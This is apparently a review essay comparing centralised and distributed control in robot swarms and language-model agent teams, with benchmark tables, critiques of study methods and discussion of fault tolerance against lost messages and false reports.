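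Robots then pass what they sense up the hierarchy, one level at a time, and motion commands travel down the same links, so the brain never has to communicate directly with every robot. A robot can also deviate briefly from its commands, such as to drive round a small obstacle, and then return to its place. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same map and goals. Unlike the elected servers described earlier, where only a majority may continue, a robot group can split in two, each half with its own brain, and merge again later. Splitting is useful for a search but would be risky for a shared list of reservations, because the two halves could accept conflicting reservations.

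Zhu and colleagues tested this with up to 12 real robots, a mixture of drones and e-pucks, in at least five trials of each task. In one task, the group had to move through a narrowing passage between walls. The brain combined the robots' readings to calculate the passage's width and ordered a narrower formation. In another, the robots had to choose the larger of two openings in a wall. Robots that saw an opening voted for it according to its size, and the robot that had first proposed the winning opening became the new brain. In a third, part of the group split off, found a missing robot between two barriers and brought it back. The robots completed all three tasks in every trial.

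Zhu and colleagues ran some of their failure tests on real robots. They switched off individual robots, including the brain, and another member took over automatically. In five further trials, also with real robots, they permanently disabled arbitrary robots. The robots still connected to the group carried on, but when a drone failed, some of the ground robots below it lost their connection. In one trial, the only drone still working recruited the ground robots it could reach and led them to the destination.

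Larger failures took place only in simulation. In a group of 65, each robot had a one-in-three chance of failing in one set of 50 trials and a two-in-three chance in another. The remaining robots reorganised in every trial, except for any that were physically stuck. In other tests, all 65 lost either vision or radio contact for up to 30 seconds. The group re-formed each time, leaving behind at most three robots.

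Zhu and colleagues also tested in simulation how large a hierarchy could become. All groups of up to 125 robots formed within the time limit, but about 5% of trials with 125 to 220 robots and about 20% with 220 to 250 did not. The number of messages per robot levelled off once groups reached around 50 robots, mainly because each robot can have only so many neighbours in view. The limit on group size seems to come from the time needed to sort a large group into position, and from small errors in following that accumulate from level to level.

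In the sweep experiment, this hierarchy performed almost as well as the central formation. With eight robots, it was equally fast and complete and only slightly less even. The difference in evenness was larger with 16 robots, at 3.7 compared with 2.1. A team can therefore get most of the efficiency of central control from a leader it can replace, although nobody has yet measured a sweep in which the leader fails halfway through.

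### Robots that lie

A replacement leader is of little use if members send it false readings. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a defence tested on up to 24 real robots and up to 120 simulated ones. The robots drive at random over a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on the percentage that are white, which is 25%. Some robots always report 0%. If nine of the 24 do so and the rest are accurate, a plain average is about 16%.

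The defence requires a robot to stake 40 tokens each time it submits an estimate. Every robot receives a few free tokens, often at first and then less and less often. Once there are as many estimates as robots, the software averages them. In later rounds, it first rejects estimates too far from the current average. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their tokens back and share the tokens staked by the rejected robots. For example, if 16 robots submit estimates and the software rejects three, the other 13 divide 120 tokens and gain about nine each. Robots that keep sending false values soon have too few tokens to take part.

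The robots keep the accounts without a server. Each has a copy of a blockchain, a shared record to which robots add entries in blocks, and a majority of them must agree on its contents. Robots exchange data only when within 10 centimetres of one another, so information spreads as they meet.

The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points in both the physical trials and simulation, even when nine of the 24 robots sent false information. The bound for unsigned messages allows at most seven such robots in a group of 24, but it does not apply here because a blockchain uses signed messages and the nine robots gave false information only about the tiles, while keeping the shared record correctly.

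The defence has several costs:

- The robots took longer to agree when there were more liars, because fewer of the estimates were usable.
- A new block takes at least 15 seconds. That is fast enough for counting tiles, but much too slow for deciding which of two robots enters an aisle.
- In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the record grew to 73.6 megabytes on each robot. The robots' memory cards could hold several weeks of this, and the messages used less than 1% of their radio capacity.
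- Honest robots can lose influence as well. In one simulated run, two of them sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen enough of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the others for the rest of the run.

The defence fails if most of the robots are faulty, which a shared software error could easily cause. Strobel and colleagues add that robots sending false data in cleverer ways could get round their simple rules, and that a swarm open to unknown robots would need some way to stop one robot from posing as several. They compared their system with a plain average that rejects nothing, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of rejecting outliers from that of the blockchain. A trusted server could also reject outliers, with less delay. The blockchain is worth using mainly when no single machine can be trusted to do this.

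### Outdoor flights and recent comparisons

Distributed control also works outside the laboratory. In 2018, Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 drones outdoors as a flock without a central controller, and the drones avoided obstacles and each other. In 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. Each drone planned its own path from its sensor data and the paths the other drones had shared. Zhu and colleagues count Zhou's planner among the high-performing methods for group navigation, but note that such methods fix in advance how the drones work together. Neither experiment tested a centrally controlled team for comparison, so the flights are evidence that distributed drones can adapt to obstacles, but not that they adapt better than centrally controlled ones.

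Experiments from 2025 and 2026 make such comparisons, mostly in simulation, and generally support the older results on efficiency. *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (2025) tested three central and four distributed methods for spreading robots over unknown areas. The central methods reliably covered the area, while three of the distributed ones often failed. The fourth was competitive with the best central methods and sometimes appeared to need fewer robots. Its rules had been carefully designed, whereas the weaker methods used simple forces of attraction and repulsion or relied on learning alone. The benchmark did not include broken links or faulty robots, and according to the paper, distributed control should have a further advantage under those conditions.

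A central controller can also become too slow with far fewer robots than Hu and colleagues found. *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs* (2026) simulates drones dropping water on a spreading wildfire. Drones under distributed control used more water and energy because each acted without counting on its neighbours' help, whereas the central controller sent drones out only when a flight was worthwhile for the whole team. But with ten drones, the central controller took 0.26 seconds to calculate each step, and a drone typically needs a new command every 0.1 seconds. Hu's server only assigned jobs, while this controller continuously recalculated every drone's movements. A designer could therefore assign jobs centrally and let the drones steer themselves.

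*CHORUS* (2026) describes a learned central model that takes in the observations of a whole team of robots and produces all their actions at once, which forces every robot to run at the same control frequency. Robots that each run their own copy of a model can run at different frequencies.

Message traffic need not be a reason to avoid distributed control. *AC-DC* (2026) simulated teams of robots that search an area together and exchange data only with each other. With 80 robots, the new method sent 15.1 megabytes, close to the 12.8 of an ideal central system, while two older distributed methods sent 120.4 and 276.8. How robots choose what to send can therefore affect traffic far more than whether they have a central controller.

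The benefit of communication between robots depends on the task. *Manufacturing Micro-Patterned Surfaces with Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) used four real robots to press dimples into an acrylic sheet. On a simple club-shaped pattern, robots that shared their past paths did no better than robots that worked independently. On a more complicated balloon dog pattern, the independent robots did worse at first. A laptop relayed the messages and an overhead camera supplied the robots' positions, so even the communicating team was not fully distributed.

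*Learning to crawl* (2025) provides another counterexample to the common belief that distributed control is more robust. It studies a single crawler with many suckers, which either respond to their own surroundings or follow a controller that uses the state of the whole body. As suckers failed, performance fell more slowly under central control. When the sucker at the head failed, the fully distributed crawler lost 60% of its performance, while the most robust central version lost less than 20%. The suckers are physically joined, so a broken one drags on the others, much as the e-puck with dead motors did. A controller that responds to the whole body is less sensitive to a failure at one point. These tests disabled only suckers, so they don't show what happens when the central controller fails.

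## Controlled comparisons of language-model teams

In many of the robot experiments, the teams differed in more than how they were controlled. For example, the cloud server that assigned jobs to drones also used a better rule for choosing a drone. With language-model agents, researchers can give every team the same model, tools and instructions, change only how the agents work together, and repeat the task hundreds of times. Even so, teams with different structures often end up with different information or different amounts of computation.

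### Five structures on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues published their comparison in December 2025 and later revised it. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one benchmark, one model and one structure. The structures are a single agent and four kinds of team: independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same tools and prompts, and matched computing budgets by giving a single agent more rounds of reasoning than each team member.

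The table shows a single agent's average success rate on five of the benchmarks and how much higher or lower each team's rate was, as a percentage of the single agent's.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
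| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |

In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The 9.2% relative gain in web browsing is only about three percentage points. Hybrid teams did nearly as well as the others in financial analysis (+73.1%) and lost the least in planning (−39.1%). On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, independent teams gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%. The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%.

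The reasons for the two extremes can be seen in the agents' logs. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall, in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one look-up and every agent could already see the inventory. The team therefore used much of its budget on messages about a job that didn't need dividing. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

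Teams took many more turns per task than a single agent, which averaged 7.2. Independent teams averaged 11.4 turns, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The overheads in the first section come from these averages. Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to them, which predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. This is an extrapolation, because most of their teams had three or four agents and the largest had nine.

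It is unclear how closely the budgets matched. The paper reports about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every structure, and almost the same overall success rate for single agents and centralised teams. Successes per token should therefore be almost the same too, yet the paper reports three times as many for single agents. This may be because the matched budget excludes some of the tokens that agents used for messages.

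The sample sizes differ too. On the software and command-line benchmarks, each combination of model and structure attempted only 20 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Averaging over eight models reduces the error, but differences of one or two points between structures still mean little.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in web-browsing teams. With all three companies' models, a centralised team did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator and strong workers also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. A designer who can afford only a few copies of the best model should therefore test them as workers before making one the orchestrator.

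### What the error figures mean

People often quote two other figures from this study, that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These cannot be ratios of wrong answers, because a single agent already failed on about 53% of the tasks and no team could fail even twice as often.

The figures are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work results when agents' mistakes spread. They are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues describe them as measuring coordination failures, but also report that independent teams have no such failures, since their members never coordinate. The ratio of failed tasks is much smaller, at about 1.1 to 1.3 according to Kim and colleagues. Calculated from the average success rates in the same paper, it is about 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for centralised ones, so teams with an orchestrator failed about as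 often as a single agent.

Independent teams were also at a disadvantage because the program that collected their answers only joined them together, without comparing them or taking a vote. Many real systems do take a vote, so these results are a poor guide to what independent agents can achieve.

### Predicting which structure will do best

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success rate from the language model's ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as overhead. On configurations left out of the fit, it explains about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the language model's ability and the number of tools and agents explains 36% (R² = 0.360), so the single agent's score and the coordination measures add little.

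The full model nevertheless picked the best structure for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for choosing at random and 54% for choosing by the language model's ability alone. The two results are compatible because choosing a structure only requires ranking the five options correctly. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues held out a whole benchmark, the model predicted its success rates poorly, so the 87% may not hold for a new kind of task.

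They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule was correct for 15 of the 16 model and benchmark combinations in the two benchmarks on software and the command line. Some average results don't fit it. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, although the single agent scored 62.9%, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it scored only 34.4%.

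Evidence for this saturation, in which extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises, became too uncertain when Kim and colleagues allowed for results from the same benchmark being related, although they call it their most robust finding. This test, their strictest, does support a different result, that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent also does well. The saturation rule is plausible, since a team has little to add when one agent rarely fails, but the exact threshold of 45% deserves little weight.

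### How much faster a team can be

Teams can also save time, up to a limit set by Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can be shared among s workers and the rest has to be done in order, the team finishes at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one worker.

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes. If 90 minutes of the work can be split equally, five agents need 10 + 18 = 28 minutes. If only 20 minutes of it can be split, they need 80 + 4 = 84 minutes.

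| Share of the job that can be divided | 2 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents | No limit on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times as fast | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The law leaves out coordination time, so real teams are usually slower than it predicts. In March 2026, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues measured the difference in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, using teams of up to five agents. Each team used one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) to write a library of mathematical functions, analyse data or draw a picture in code. Each job had twenty parts. To match the three rows of the table, the researchers varied how many parts had to wait for others.

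In one experiment, each agent received its parts before the start. In the other, the agents chose parts for themselves while exchanging messages.

| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Delay from the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical team that divided its own work was slower than a single agent. Its members wrote to the same file at once, overwrote files that another agent had finished, and started parts before the ones they depended on were ready. They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent communicated but completed nothing.

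These teams did lose less time to slow members. With fixed assignments, everyone may have to wait for one slow agent, but agents that choose their own work can take over parts the slow agent has not started. The median saving was about a second per round, far too little to make up for the conflicts.

On jobs where most parts could not start until others were finished, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were 1.13 times as fast. In teams that chose their own work, token use rose with the number of agents but speed did not.

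Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned work centralised, but the work was divided beforehand, like the lanes in the floor-sweeping experiment, and no controller ran during the job. A live orchestrator could reassign a slow agent's parts or notice that two agents were about to change the same file. It would also take time and tokens, and it could make mistakes. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of assigning work in advance, which is possible only if someone already knows the parts and their order.

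It also did not test a well-organised distributed team. Warehouse robots that share a token update the record of planned paths one at a time, and a similar rule for claiming parts and locking files would prevent many of the conflicts that slowed these agents. The 19 failed tests occurred when agents coordinated by conversation alone.

### Between the extremes

A designer can also give some parts of a job to a central system and others to a distributed one. Peng, Lin and colleagues tested fifteen settings of this kind with the same model and the same five agents in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (October 2026).

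At setting 0, the whole question goes to a central system, which plans, chooses workers and reviews their results. At setting 1, it goes to a distributed system, in which the agent holding the question can answer it, split it or pass it on. Between these settings, a coordinator first splits the question into pieces and sends each piece to one of the two systems at random. From 0 to 0.5, the pieces are small, and the chance that a piece goes to the distributed system rises from 0 to 1. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger, and this chance starts again near 0.

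| Test | Whole question, central | Whole question, distributed | Best intermediate setting | Pieces sent to the distributed system at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% | Nearly all |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | About 20% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | All |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on similar questions | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | Half or almost none (a tie) |
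| RBench-T (graduate-level problems) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | Almost none |
| SMFR (another reasoning test) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | Almost none |

An intermediate setting was best in five of the six cases, but this is weak evidence that mixing the two kinds of control helps. The last column shows that in three of those five cases, the best setting sent all or almost all the pieces to one system, and in a fourth, such a setting tied for first place. Peng and colleagues also warn that mixing may not be the cause.

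Splitting the question seems to matter more. The central system got 66.2% of MMLU-Pro questions right when it received them whole and 82.4% when it received nearly all of them in small pieces. The same change raised its BBH score from 21.7% to 75.0% but made little difference on AIME. The coordinator also combined the answers differently at these settings, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of splitting.

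Peng and colleagues ran each setting only three times, or twice with practice on similar questions. They also tested thirteen intermediate settings and only two extremes, so an intermediate setting was more likely to score highest by chance. On MMLU-Pro without practice, the best intermediate setting scored between 85.2% and 86.3%, which overlaps with the fully distributed system's range of 82.1% to 85.7%. With practice, the distributed system scored about 46% in one run and 82% in the other, so its average of 64.3% is unreliable.

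### Planning for robots

An older comparison found a clearer benefit from hybrid control. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to plan for simulated robots that moved or lifted boxes. They compared four arrangements:

- One central model plans for all the robots.
- Each robot has its own model, and the models speak in turn until one of them declares the plan final.
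- A central model proposes a plan, and the robots' models then discuss it in turn.
- A central model makes the plan, each robot's model checks its own part, and the central model revises the plan until every robot's model agrees.

The arrangement with checks by each robot's model had the highest success rate on all four tasks. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) reports that on one task with 4 to 32 robots, this arrangement succeeded in 82.5% of runs, compared with 25% for models that only talked to each other. Models that spoke in turn often repeated each other or kept proposing the same action. The central model working alone used the fewest tokens. With few robots, it did about as well as the best arrangement, but it got much worse as the number grew. In the simulated warehouse, where robots could collide, it did worse than the best arrangement however many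 robots there were.

All the models had full information about the situation, so the checks helped without adding any. In Ao and colleagues' scheduling test, a reviewer without extra information made no difference, but here GPT-4's plans often broke the rules or led to collisions, so the reviewers had errors to correct.

The low score for conversation is partly due to the token limits of the 2023 models. GPT-4 could handle 8,192 tokens at once and GPT-3.5 only 4,097. Chen and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the conversation exceeded the token limit or if the models did not agree within a set number of rounds. Each model's prompt included what the others had said, so large teams reached the limit quickly.

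### Finding a tool without a directory

*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that could see their own tools and immediate neighbours, but not what the rest of the network could do. The benchmark has more than 100,000 tools, each held by one agent. Each task names the tools it needs, and the agents must pass requests along until the requests reach the agents that hold those tools. Each tool transforms text with a secret key, so no agent can guess the result.

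| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agents decide from what they see at the moment | 5.2% |
| The same, with instructions to ask for help and forward requests | 7.8% |
| The starting agent knows every owner and the shortest route | 33.6% |
| Every agent forwards every request to all its neighbours | 40.6% |
| Agents learn routes in advance and remember what worked | 53.7% |

Knowing the route was not enough for the starting agent, because it could contact only its neighbours and the agents further along made their own decisions. Forwarding everything worked better but produced many unnecessary requests. Cheng and colleagues designed the most successful method. Neighbours first exchange information about routes on practice tasks, which spreads knowledge of distant tools through the network. Each agent then records which neighbours led to a result. This method completed more tasks than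 forwarding everything, with fewer unnecessary requests.

Cheng and colleagues write that central access to all the tools gives the highest success, but their main table has no score for this setup because the full list of tools was too long for the model to read. The benchmark therefore does not show how much worse the agents perform without a central directory. Such a directory could be a searchable database, which an agent can use without reading all of it. The results matter mainly where no shared directory is possible, such as with personal agents whose owners keep their tools and data private.

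### When teams receive different information

In DecArena, removing the directory changes both what the agents know and who decides. Many other comparisons of language-model teams also change more than one thing at once. Suppose an orchestrator with three researchers beats a single agent at answering questions. If each researcher searches the web, the team may have read three times as many pages as the single agent, which might have done equally well with the same pages.

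*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that Ao and colleagues proved a general version of this point. If two teams differ in both structure and access to information, we cannot tell from their results which of the two caused the difference. A fair test must give both teams the same outside information and the same limit on what reaches the final decision-maker.

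Kim and colleagues meet part of this requirement, since all their teams had the same tools. But a single agent keeps everything it has read in one history, whereas an orchestrator works from its agents' messages, which leave out some of the detail. That loss is arguably part of what a team is, but it means the comparison also depends on how well the agents write summaries.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, directly measured the effect of dividing information among agents. They compared agents that each knew part of a situation and talked until they reached a decision with a single agent of the same model that received all the parts. In two tasks, a pair of agents planned a menu, from numbers in one task and partly from written descriptions of the guests' tastes in the other. In the third, a leader and two workers divided ten jobs among themselves.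 The table shows the scores of agents without calculation tools, as percentages of the best possible result. Each cell gives the score for the agents that talked, then the score for the single agent.

| Model | Menu from numbers | Menu from descriptions | Dividing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 / 97 | 56 / 91 | 80 / 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 53 / 80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92 / 96 | 65 / 76 | 60 / 59 |
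| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 / 95 | 28 / 85 | 50 / 41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29 / 92 | 30 / 81 | 55 / 57 |

The loss in performance from dividing information among agents depended heavily on the task and the model. GPT-5.1 did almost as well when the agents had to exchange numbers, but much worse when they had to exchange descriptions, and 40% of its menus in the description task broke a rule. GPT-4.1-mini could plan a menu from numbers nearly perfectly when it worked alone, but it almost never succeeded when the agents had to share the numbers in conversation.

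When the task was to divide jobs, some weaker models did as well or better in conversation than alone. The clearest case was Qwen3-30B with calculation tools, which scored 60 in conversation and 36 alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that talking gives agents a chance to notice and correct mistakes. The leader still made the final decision in this task, so the team had distributed information but central authority.

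Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead varied the structure while giving every agent the same market data and no web search. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

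| Structure | Brier score | Price per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages in a fixed order | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents, forecasts averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| An orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |
| The market's own price | 0.152 | |

No difference between any two structures was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that discussion until agreement is worse than the other structures, and about 2,500 to settle most of the remaining comparisons. On the questions that every structure completed, independent agents and the orchestrated team were practically equal, though each forecast cost about three times as much with the orchestrator.

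Discussion may have made forecasts worse on one question, which asked whether the oil price would reach a certain level. The market gave this a 59% chance, and it happened. The three structures without repeated discussion forecast between 55% and 85%, while the debating agents ended at 12% and those that had to agree ended at 15%. This is a single case, which the researchers chose because the structures disagreed so much.

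Team structure also had little chance to affect the results in this test. Every agent could see the market price, which was already about as accurate as the best team, and none could look for new information. A task that required agents to gather information might show clearer differences between the structures, but keeping the agents' information equal would be harder.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did not match computing budgets, arguing that some structures work partly by using many tokens and that a common limit would cut them short. Their three-stage team used about 55,000 tokens per question, and their independent agents used about 15,000. Kim and colleagues matched budgets, which leaves each member of a team with less computing than a single agent. Matched budgets are more useful to a buyer with a fixed amount to spend, but a buyer who mainly wants the best answer needs to see how each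 structure performs without the limit and what it costs.

### Results from older models

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. Chen and colleagues' ranking is the least likely to hold for current models, because short memory caused some of the failures and they can read far longer conversations.

The gains that Kim and colleagues measured also depend on how good a single agent is. In financial analysis, their centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent, which succeeded on about a third of the tasks. If a newer model succeeds on 80% of the tasks alone, even a perfect team can do only 25% better. Teams may still bring large gains on harder tasks that can be divided. Kim and colleagues tested their statistical model on newer language models only for web browsing, where its predictions of team success rates were off by 6.1 percentage points on average.

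Amdahl's law will limit the speedup of teams built from any model, because even a better model cannot start a step before it has the results that step needs. A better model may, however, divide the job so that fewer steps have to wait. Current models already differ in how close their teams come to the limit. On jobs where 90% of the work could be shared and each agent was assigned fixed parts, the speedup of Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams was not significantly below the law's limit, while that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash teams was.

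DecArena is a newer benchmark, but the results above come from a model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single powerful graphics processor. Stronger models might forward requests more sensibly, but an agent that sees only its neighbours would still have to search for a distant tool or learn in advance where it is.

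## Language-model teams with faulty members and broken links

In most of these comparisons, every agent worked properly and every message arrived. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, tested teams that lose messages or have a member that sends false information. In their simulated game, four defenders protect a region from two or four intruders for 40 seconds. A defender that reaches an intruder destroys it but is then out of action itself. If an intruder enters the region, the episode counts as a breach. Once a second, a language model chooses tasks such as pursuing an intruder, holding a station or scouting, and conventional software does the steering. The model is the low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite unless stated otherwise. Ullah and colleagues compared three teams:

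- In the commander team, one defender's model assigns a task to every defender. If that defender is lost, another takes over.
- In the auction team, each defender scores the possible tasks with a written formula, and its model can adjust the scores only within narrow limits. The defenders settle conflicts with the consensus-based auction of Choi and colleagues.
- Independent defenders use the same formula, but each takes the task with its own highest score. They still tell each other where they have seen intruders.

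Each team played from 30 starting positions, with both numbers of intruders and under five network conditions, for 900 episodes in total. The table gives breach rates, with the change from the ideal network in percentage points and its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Network | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 25% | 15% | 23% |
| 30% of messages lost at random | 23% (−2; −16 to +13) | 17% (+2; −13 to +17) | 25% (+2; −11 to +14) |
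| Same average loss, in bursts | 35% (+10; −6 to +26) | 15% (0; −15 to +15) | 32% (+8; −6 to +23) |
| One defender sends false positions | 37% (+12; −4 to +27) | 20% (+5; −6 to +16) | 27% (+3; −14 to +21) |
| Short radio range | 43% (+18; +1 to +36) | 13% (−2; −13 to +10) | 35% (+12; −3 to +26) |

Across the four conditions without false reports, the commander team had breaches in 32% of episodes, the auction team in 15% and the independent defenders in 29%. The auction team's breach rate was 17 percentage points lower than the commander team's (9 to 24), and most of that difference came from episodes with four intruders.

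The evidence about broken links is weaker. Only the commander's result with short radio range has an interval that excludes zero, with its breach rate rising 20 points more than the auction team's (interval 2 to 38). With false reports, the two teams' increases differed by only 7 points (interval −15 to +28), so this experiment doesn't establish that a commander is easier to mislead.

### Structure, formula or model

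The auction team and the independent defenders used the same model and formula, so the 14-point difference (6 to 22) comes from the auction. On the ideal network, two or more independent defenders had the same task in 68% of checks, while the auction defenders never did. Across the four conditions without false reports, the independent defenders left known intruders unpursued 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the auction team.

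The commander's disadvantage is harder to attribute to its structure. The commander rarely gave two defenders the same task, and it left known intruders without a pursuer 14% of the time, about as often as the auction team. But it was much worse at finding intruders. Its model ordered scouting in only 16 of 39,077 assignments, whereas defenders in the other two teams spent about half their time scouting before they saw anyone. Intruders went unseen 59% of the time against the commander and 41% against the auction team. The written formula gives scouting a value, so much of the auction team's advantage probably comes from the formula. A central server could apply the same formula and compute the best assignment, but Ullah and colleagues did not test this.

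An auction team whose models could set the formula's weights themselves and ignore intruders altogether had a breach rate of 53%, compared with 15% for the original auction team and 32% for the commander, although it was still distributed and used the auction. With a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the result depended far less on the formula. On the ideal network with four intruders, the auction team with this freedom had breaches in 7 of 30 episodes with GPT-6.1 Sol and 23 with the low-cost model. The low-cost model also had breaches in 7 when it had to keep to the narrow limits.

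GPT-6.1 Sol was also a better commander. Episodes with a breach fell from 15 to 8 of 60 on the ideal network, and from 22 to 4 of 60 with false reports, a drop of 30 percentage points (18 to 42). When both teams used this model on the ideal network with four intruders, the commander's team had 8 breaches in 30 episodes and the auction team had 7. A capable model can remove most of the difference between the structures when messages arrive. Ullah and colleagues did not test the stronger commander with short radio range, where 39% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task never arrived.

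Two features of the game favour the commander. The commander was never the defender that sent false reports, and the simulation paused while the models worked. GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 5.7 seconds to answer, which would be a serious delay in a real attack lasting 40 seconds.

### When part of a message is missing

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of web, office and programming tasks. They compared a chain of agents, a supervisor with a worker, and a "flat" team. With these faults, the flat team completed 53.0% of tasks, the chain 3.3%, and the supervisor and worker 3.2%.

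This is weaker evidence for peers over a supervisor than it looks, because the flat team was the same chain with one extra link, which carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision. When the usual message with this evidence was lost, the extra link raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When the fault came earlier, before the worker had any evidence to send, the teams differed by less than one percentage point. Five of the six types of fault in the main comparison affected the evidence message, where the extra link helps most. Some tasks also counted as failures if the evidence did not arrive, even when the final answer was right. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of a second path, which a designer could also give to a supervisor.

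Lost messages usually caused visible errors or time-outs. Incomplete messages were harder to notice, and 76.2% of the failures they caused gave no immediate warning. In one run, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the agent responsible for checking it accepted it anyway. The extra link prevented many failures of other kinds, so about half of the flat team's remaining failures were silent, compared with 18% to 19% in the other two teams.

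The remedy depends on the fault. In a separate test with 106 failures, resending messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 68%, while checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed only the other 32%. When the same fault affected every path by which the evidence could arrive, the two remedies together fixed none of the 18 runs.

### A faulty worker and a faulty orchestrator

Kim and colleagues estimated from logs how far agents' own mistakes spread. Planting a mistake in a chosen agent measures this more directly. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using six existing systems that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. With one faulty worker, performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains. But the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical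 teams, depending on how the researchers introduced the errors, so it is uncertain how large the advantage of hierarchical teams is.

Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top, which sees answers from several agents and can reject a bad one. In the main experiment, that agent was never faulty. In a smaller test on 164 programming problems, they introduced faults into either the agent that assigns the work or the agent that does it. One system scored 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty worker. Another scored 22.0 and 26.8. A faulty task-giver did more harm in both systems, but the difference was only seven or eight problems.

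The difference was much larger for false information. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a plausible false claim and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They used two systems in which a hub exchanges messages with every worker.

| Where the false claim started | LangGraph | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 100% | 100% |
| Worker | 9.7% | 15.9% |

A worker's claim reaches the other workers only if the hub accepts it and passes it on. The hub therefore stops most errors that start elsewhere from spreading, but its own errors reach every worker.

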